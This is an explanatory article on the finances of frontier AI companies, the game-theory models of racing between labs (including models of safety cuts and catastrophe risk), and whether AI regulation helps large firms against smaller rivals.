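# The incentives of the dominant AI companies: the race, limits on smaller rivals, and exposure to an investment bust

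## The companies, what they build and who pays for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of American companies train most frontier models. A company or division that trains them is called a frontier lab, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Capital spending buys lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips, though Amazon's share also covers robots and satellites.

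Frontier labs often ask governments to regulate AI, and critics often reply that the labs want rules because they would hurt smaller rivals, which may be unable to afford compliance costs that a large company can absorb. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. When regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves rather than the public, it is called regulatory capture. People also disagree about whether the dominant companies would fail if AI investment collapsed or are rich enough to survive. Both issues are hard to assess for "the AI companies" as a group because the companies get their money in very different ways.

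### Where each company's money comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are platforms, large technology companies that pay for AI partly with money from their other businesses. Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $96.3 billion from Google Services, the division that holds search and most of its advertising, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta also makes most of its money from advertising. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, which is the use of its data centres over the internet. Amazon gets most of its revenue from its shops and most of its profit from the cloud. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the quarter, of which its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, earned $17.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*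 (2026).

These older businesses no longer cover the whole bill. The four platforms' combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald found that free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares. In *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), Gerut quoted an analyst who described the company as paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Alphabet still earned $40.6 billion in operating income in the quarter, so the remark is somewhat overstated, but it would have made little sense a year earlier.

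OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs whose main business is AI, with no older, profitable business to fund it. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue passed $10 billion for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Investors cover these losses. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), a record for a listing's initial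 proceeds, which exclude any extra shares the banks take up afterwards. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and is meanwhile raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue figure comes from a filing with the US securities regulator, while OpenAI's comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made by its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI includes only its own share in some partner channels, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 explained in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a cloud company sells $100 worth of a lab's model and keeps $20, the lab's revenue is $100 by Anthropic's method and $80 by OpenAI's. The $7 billion gap between the two labs is therefore probably smaller than it looks, though it is unclear by how much.

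xAI, which makes the Grok models, fits neither group neatly. It sits inside SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, so it does have an older business beside it, but one much smaller than Google's search engine or Amazon's cloud. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion at first, then $85.7 billion in total once its banks had taken up extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It also rents out computing power. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, which either side can leave at 90 days' notice, according to the investor site inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

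Most of the chips come from Nvidia. In the quarter to late October it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, nearly all of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in their latest quarter. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products. Specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought another $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

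Some of those buyers are data-centre renters, companies that fill buildings with chips and rent out the capacity. CoreWeave does little else. Oracle also has a long-established software business, which makes it partly a platform.

The smaller rivals are developers with far less capital than the leading labs. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the best-known example. Very large technology companies such as Meta and China's Alibaba have also published open-weight models, so a rule against open-weight models would affect some very large firms as well as small ones.

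The table compares eight of the companies. Revenue is for the latest quarter and capital spending is the plan for all of 2026, so the two are not comparable.

| Company | Type | Main source of money | Latest 2026 figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Platform | Search and advertising | Revenue $127.6bn; capital spending $195–205bn | Xinhua; Fitzgerald |
| Amazon | Platform | Cloud and retail | Revenue $201.9bn; capital spending $220bn | Xinhua; Fitzgerald |
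| Microsoft | Platform | Software and cloud | Capital spending $170bn | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | Platform | Advertising | Capital spending $135–145bn | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic | Independent lab | Business customers, investors | Revenue $17bn | Nolan |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | Investors, subscribers, business customers | Revenue $10bn | The Straits Times |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Lab inside an older company | Share sale, rockets and satellites | $15bn a year in rent from Anthropic | inter.capital |
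| Nvidia | Chip supplier | Data-centre chips | Revenue $115.8bn | NVIDIA |

### What a frontier model costs to train and run

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and many AI laws use the number of FLOPs in training to decide which models they cover. A common rule of thumb is six FLOPs for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens then needs about

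6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Suppose one chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip manages in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips, and cost about $140 million. This is only an illustration, because newer chips do more for the money and the leading labs now train with more operations than this. It also leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that precede the final run.

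Running the model takes less computing per token than training it, about two FLOPs for each active parameter, but it continues for as long as people use the model. In many current models, only a small part of the parameters are active for a given token. The model in the example uses 10¹² FLOPs for every token it reads or writes, so after 100 trillion tokens, running it has taken as much computing as training it did. A billion users at a thousand tokens a day each would reach that total in 100 days, and Google's Gemini app already has a billion users. Software agents that work for hours on one task use far more tokens than a chat does. Meta told investors that its Muse AI is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

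These costs favour large companies in several ways. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so $140 million of training comes to $140 per customer for a company with a million customers and 14 cents for one with a billion. Large buyers also get cheaper compute. Nolan reported that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to compute bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Few start-ups can convince a supplier that they will survive long enough to pay for a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars. The expense also recurs quickly, because leads are short. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, at six to twelve months. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from the spring of 2026, described the lead passing from OpenAI to Google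 to Anthropic within about half a year.

But the same speed gives smaller rivals an opening. Efficiency gains such as the one Meta expects make last year's level of ability much cheaper to reproduce, and plenty of customers need no more than that. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that some companies had begun to look at cheaper models by the time Anthropic first filed for its listing. PitchBook's analysts doubt that this threatens the leaders much. They accept that open-weight models narrow the gap on benchmarks, but argue that these models lack the support and the integration into a customer's own systems that keep the biggest customers loyal. Anthropic's figures fit this view so far. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, equal to some 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. That pressure on prices is real,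 but it comes from all competitors together, including OpenAI, which has also been cutting its prices aggressively. Size therefore matters much more for a company that wants to stay at the frontier than for one content to follow some months behind.

### Rivals that own and supply one another

These companies are often one another's competitors, shareholders, suppliers and customers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and holds an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which drew on Amazon's filings. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity on chips Amazon designed, and sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Google, whose Gemini competes directly with Anthropic's Claude, has agreed with the chip designer Broadcom to provide Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity on Google's chips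 from 2027 to 2031. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. SpaceX collects rent from Anthropic, which competes directly with SpaceX's own lab, xAI.

Nvidia sells to nearly all of these companies and is the main supplier of the largest. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website through which most makers of open-weight models distribute their work. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own the main website where the smallest companies distribute their models.

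These ties complicate both claims. A rule that slowed Anthropic down might help Google's Gemini but also lose Google a large customer, so a company's interest in a rule is not always clear from the market it competes in. Part of what an investor puts into a lab can return to the investor as payment for compute, and financial trouble at one company can then spread to others.

### What counts as an investment bust

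People use "crash" and "bubble" for several events, so "investment bust" here means a sharp and lasting fall in the money available for AI building. Share prices can fall without one. After Alphabet published its results on 28 October, its shares lost more than 11% in after-hours trading, and the fall eventually took almost $500 billion off the company's value, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). But Alphabet kept building, having just confirmed its capital spending plan for 2026 and told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027.

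A single AI company could fail without an industry-wide investment bust. In the spring, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for its future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster, according to a report relayed by Axios. Revenue growth has since sped up. If it had not, and OpenAI had defaulted, other labs might well have taken over its data centres and customers, and total spending on AI need not have fallen much. In a bust, several large companies would cut their capital spending plans at once, and investors would refuse new money to both sound and weak borrowers for a year or more.

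By that standard there was no bust in late 2026. Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $252 billion from share sales in June and November, although not all of SpaceX's part is for AI. Still, one of the three events can lead to another. A platform that pays for its data centres out of profits can ignore its share price for a long time, but one that pays by issuing shares, as Alphabet did in June, has to sell more of them to raise the same sum when the price drops. Its existing shareholders may eventually prefer that it build less.

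## Why each company keeps spending on the race

A company such as Alphabet can have good reasons to keep building while its share price falls, even if it suspects that the industry is building too much, because its earnings depend on what its rivals build. Economists have studied such races since the 1970s, and in 2026 several applied the theory to frontier labs.

### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms serve an AI market worth 100. Each firm can build a large new data centre, which costs 40, or hold back and keep its old equipment running, which costs 10. If both do the same, they split the market equally. If only one builds, it takes 90 and its rival gets 10. The table shows one firm's profit in each case.

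| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds | 50 − 40 = 10 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| Firm holds back | 10 − 10 = 0 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

If its rival builds, a firm earns 10 by building and nothing by holding back. If its rival holds back, the firm earns 50 by building and 40 by holding back. Building earns more in both cases, so both firms build and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

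Suppose the market proves to be worth only 60 after both firms have built. Each spent 40 and takes 30, so each loses 10, which is a small-scale investment bust. Had they known in advance, neither would have built. With these costs and shares, building is the better choice whenever the firms expect a market above 75, but two builders cover their costs only if it exceeds 80. If they expect 76, both build even though each expects to lose 2, because a firm that held back alone would expect to lose 2.4. Either firm would leave the market instead if it could do so at no cost.

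The result depends heavily on the assumption that a lone builder takes a share of 90. If it took only 70, it would earn 30, less than the 40 it gets when both firms hold back. A firm facing a builder would also do better by holding back, earning 20 instead of 10. The race disappears once the lone builder's share drops below 80, so this explanation of AI spending works only if a firm that falls behind loses most of its market. The evidence on this is mixed. Technical leads are short, which suggests that a firm can survive falling behind, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each lost the lead and kept large businesses. But all of them kept building while they were behind, so their experience is little evidence of what would happen to a large lab that stopped.

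### Patent races

In the older theory, firms compete to make the same discovery. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay a sum up front and then finish at a random date. A firm that pays more is likely to finish earlier, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. As more firms enter, each one spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Loury found that firms waste money duplicating one another's work, because each ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals' chances. He also found that too many firms enter, and that if very small research programmes are inefficient, firms keep entering until no profit is left.

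The incentive to overspend on a race depends largely on the winner taking everything. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares two versions of a race between two firms for a patent worth 0.23. When the loser gets nothing, each firm's research effort is 0.167, almost twice the 0.085 that would maximise their joint profit, and the competition destroys about 12% of the race's value to them. When the loser can copy the discovery instantly and for free, each firm's effort is only 0.073, against a joint optimum of 0.129, because each would rather wait to copy the other. In general, the firms spend too much if losing the race is worth less to them than still being in it.

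Frontier AI lies somewhere between these cases. Rivals can copy part of a new model's ability through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but they cannot copy a data centre or a customer base. An independent lab that clearly lost the race might also lose the investors who cover its costs, so its payoff from losing could be close to zero. If Alphabet lost, it would still have its advertising business, unless a rival's AI also took that business.

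In these models, "too much" spending means more than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Customers and other industries also gain from research. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56% to society and 25% to the innovating firm. Spending that is wasteful for AI companies as a group may therefore be good for everyone else, if the product is safe.

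### Races that can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a risk that patent races lack, an accident that ruins the winner and the losers together. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

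Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n with n teams. The teams stop cutting when the two sides are equal:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

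With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own carelessness matters less to it. Halving enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close.

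The teams in this model spend no money and decide only once, so it explains why teams cut corners on safety better than why companies build data centres. A team's own choices also affect the danger, unlike in some other models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe would hurt leader and follower equally, so the risk cancels out when a racer compares leading with following. That leaves the fear of coming second, which is very strong in the paper because it assumes the winner gains decisive military and economic dominance. This assumption fits rival states better than companies selling subscriptions.

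### Gan's model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. The paper follows three labs through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, which makes models stronger. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute, and the rest serves customers. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, and a lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever share it chooses. A lab that cuts research from 50% of its compute to 25% therefore needs 22.1 months to make the progress it would have made in 18.

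The labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of what they jointly stand to earn at the end. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied.

The labs also share a risk, because a catastrophe at any one of them, such as a loss of control over an AI system, destroys the future profits of all three. The danger comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Safety knowledge grows each month and lowers both dangers, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75%, a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

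Each lab then asks whether one more month of delay is worth it. The benefit is the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. Gan calls the smallest fall that would persuade a lab to wait its hurdle:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount on later profits, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. The discount appears three times because a lab takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, because the labs arrive together and one of them wins the prize however fast they go. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as it would under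 the common rule.

| Case | Compute used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
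| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule that gives 69 months is drastic because it would cut capability research to less than a thousandth of the labs' compute, so progress would depend on the growth of that compute. The version with at most a year's delay is closer to what a government might impose, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

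The share of the racing that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. In Gan's calculation, the risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of that gap. Making each lab count all the hazard it adds first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other: a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second. The average is then 44%, which makes the contest the smaller cause.

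These percentages depend on an assumption about how much a head start is worth. Gan had no independent evidence for this and chose the value of κ that makes three labs put half their compute into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and the shared hazard don't explain. With κ at half that value, the labs put 8% into research and the risk falls to 49%. The exercise does show that, at a full-speed risk of 75%, impatience and the shared hazard cannot explain such a fast race by themselves.

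Adding labs makes each one race harder, as the last rows of the table show. Each lab has another rival to win the prize from, and it counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. This assumes that new labs don't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but Gan finds that total risk still rises with the number of labs across the range tested, from one to five.

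Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a shared frontier. Each would then weigh the whole danger against its own impatience and choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, open releases come late and leave much private, and foreign rivals can read them too. Labs in Gan's model also pay nothing extra for the research they publish. In Doraszelski's model of a race, firms do pay for research, and free copying leads them all to do too little of it. Labs that published everything would therefore probably go even slower.

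The calibration fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes racing labs settle on 50% research. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a lab that hurries is exposed to it for less time, and delay is much less useful. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50% does better either by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can than by matching them. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, labs still race, putting the maximum 95% into research in a nine-month or twelve-month takeoff.

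The calibration also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher. If the survey estimates also hold for a full-speed takeoff, the headline figures don't apply. The labs would still race at such low risks, but impatience and the shared hazard would be enough to explain why.

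A more basic limit is that Gan's model does not explain capital spending. Its labs choose how to use their compute, but the model assumes that the amount grows. The labs also get no income from customers along the way. The same incentives would presumably lead a lab to buy more chips, but the model does not show how many.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves little. If only one lab adopts the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, does not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own pace.

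*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms by a different argument. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). This matches the two-firm example at an expected market of 76, except that here no firm can avoid the loss by leaving the race.

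In the same model, labs have a reason to ask for regulation that is unrelated to limiting smaller rivals. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the two-firm example, a rule that stopped both from building would raise each firm's profit from 10 to 40. Customers might reasonably call such a rule a cartel. A lab's support for limits on the race is therefore not enough to show whether the lab wants safety, higher profits or both.

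Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a government. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a hazard that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

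- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety, but either may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also describes firms that, when the risk is high relative to profits, would like to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

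Restraint depends heavily on whether the firms can see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that across part of the middle range, restraint then survives only if this delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis set their safety level only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival's restraint. Frontier labs release new models every few months and do respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to their rivals seems more realistic.

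### What executives say, and the reply from revenue

Executives have described the choice much as the two-firm example does. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could put spare data centres to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk for Meta.

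The example shows how such a claim can be true for each company and still leave them all worse off when they act on it. If a firm holds back after its rival has built, and the market turns out to be worth 100, it earns 0 instead of 10. If it builds too and the market is worth only 60, it loses 10 instead of 4. Spending too little is the more expensive mistake, since it leaves the firm 10 worse off rather than 6. But if both firms had held back, each would have been 30 better off than if both had built, at either market size.

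Pichai's point about spare data centres is reasonable for a company that has misjudged its own needs. It is weaker if the whole industry has overbuilt, since there would be a glut of capacity and chips lose value as newer ones appear.

An independent lab has no other business to cover the losses from a mistake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a New York Times conference in December 2025 that a lab that buys too little compute has to turn customers away, and one that buys far too much could go bankrupt. OpenAI was still spending more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although these risks ought to make independent labs more careful than platforms.

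Companies may keep spending partly because they misjudge the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in frontier AI, alongside the race for market share. The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest bidder to be whoever most overestimated the prize. In the two-firm example, if firms' estimates of the market differ, those that expect more than 75 will build, and they will be too optimistic on average. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for more such insurance, but the winner's curse is well known from auctions.

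The companies' best defence of their spending is that customers are buying. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. A year later, Google's cloud revenue had doubled to $31 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs. The data centres do have customers, although part of the cloud companies' revenue comes from labs that pay with investors' money.

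However, fast-growing revenue does not settle whether the companies are overspending. If the market in the example were worth 200 and both firms built, each would earn 60, but each would have earned 90 if both had held back. The reply succeeds only if building itself enlarges the market. If two firms would have shared a market of 100 by holding back, building leaves them better off only if it raises the market above 160.

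In AI this is quite possible. Businesses pay for software agents that work for hours on one task, and no such product existed until labs had trained models good enough to run it. The race models mostly leave out this possibility, and that is their main weakness in explaining capital spending. The companies probably wouldn't all be richer if none of them had built. But each year they choose whether to spend another few tens of billions of dollars, and some of that money attracts customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival.

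## How to tell whether a rule helps large firms against small ones

R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes AI rules that lawmakers write with the leading companies' help as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats", meaning that the rules also shield those companies from competition. Whether a particular rule does this depends on who has to follow it, what it costs them and how their customers react. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly in older industries such as oil, road haulage and cement.

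### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new firms, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share.

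Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with anyone who opened a new refinery. The official reason for the limit was national defence, but Stigler argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply because the treasury would have kept the proceeds.

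The $5 billion came to only about $25 for each American, too little for most people to organise against such a scheme. A small group of producers can much more easily lobby and pay for campaigns, as ProMarket (2021) explains in an account of Stigler's theory.

Stigler pointed out that the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He also cited truck weight limits from the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the country, states set looser limits where railway journeys were long and trucks were less of a threat. However, they also set looser limits where the roads were better, as a regulator who cared only about road damage would have done. Another contributor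 to ProMarket thinks that Stigler "overclaims" in saying that industries acquire regulation as a rule, and the trucking figures support a weaker claim, that industry interests are one influence among several.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how a rule can serve private interests and still have sincere supporters. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they remove the competition for a day. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. He concluded that efforts to gain from regulation succeed most where the public also has a real concern. Critics of the frontier labs often cast them as the bootleggers and people who fear AI disasters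 as the Baptists, but a company can both fear those disasters and gain from the rules.

### When a firm gains from higher costs

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

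Suppose a large firm sells an AI subscription to 50 million customers at $20 a month, and small rivals sell a similar one to 20 million. A new rule adds $4 a month to the rivals' cost of serving each customer, but only $1 to the large firm's, because it has automated the work. For every $1 that the price rises, 1 million people cancel. For every $1 that the rivals' profit per customer falls, they serve 3 million fewer people. If the large firm keeps its 50 million customers and the price rises by P dollars, the number of people the rivals stop serving must equal the number who cancel:

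3 × (4 − P) = 1 × P, so P = 3.

The price rises to $23. The large firm takes in $3 more per customer and spends $1 more, so it gains $100 million a month. The rivals take in $3 more per customer but spend $4 more, so they earn $1 less on each. They also have 3 million fewer customers.

The large firm's gain depends heavily on how readily customers cancel when the price rises. If each $1 increase made 9 million people cancel, the price would rise by only $1 and the large firm would gain nothing. If nobody ever cancelled, the price would rise by the full $4. If everyone left at the smallest increase, the price couldn't rise at all and the large firm would pay the extra dollar itself.

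The effect also depends on which rivals the rule covers. If it exempts half of them, the exempt firms take on customers as the price goes up, so the price rises by only $1.50 and the large firm gains 50 cents per customer instead of $2. If all the rivals are exempt, the price stays at $20 and the large firm loses $50 million a month. A law that applies only to the largest developers is therefore a poor way for them to raise their rivals' costs, unless some of those rivals are large too.

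Salop and Scheffman point out that raising rivals' costs is often a safer strategy than cutting prices to drive them out. A firm that cuts its prices loses money first and hopes to recover it later, whereas raising rivals' costs can increase its profits immediately, even if every rival stays in business. A compulsory product standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. For example, a lab that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would pay little more if a law required every lab to do so.

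### Fixed costs and exemptions

Some compliance costs don't depend on the number of customers. Auditing a model, for example, costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Such costs don't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so rivals that stay in business have no reason to serve fewer people. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, these costs help the dominant firm by making some rivals close or deterring new ones from starting.

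Suppose a duty costs every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, which is Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. It is 2% for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 20% for one with $50 million.

The large company pays the $10 million too, so it gains only if it makes at least that much extra profit from customers whose suppliers have closed or never opened. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $20 million of new sales, which is less than half the revenue of a single $50 million rival. A large firm can therefore gain from a fixed cost quite easily, but it has to win those customers, who may go to a different competitor.

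A government can protect the smallest firms by exempting them from a rule. The last column of the table shows a rule that exempts companies with revenue under $500 million and costs every other company $50 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $10m duty on every firm | $50m duty with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| Just under $500 million | 2% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 10% |
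| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.07% |

Now the smallest firms pay nothing, but a firm loses 10% of its revenue as soon as it grows past $500 million. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, it has to reach $600 million before it is as well off as it was just below the line. It may decide to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. The largest firms then face less competition from mid-sized ones, which are probably better placed than tiny start-ups to challenge them.

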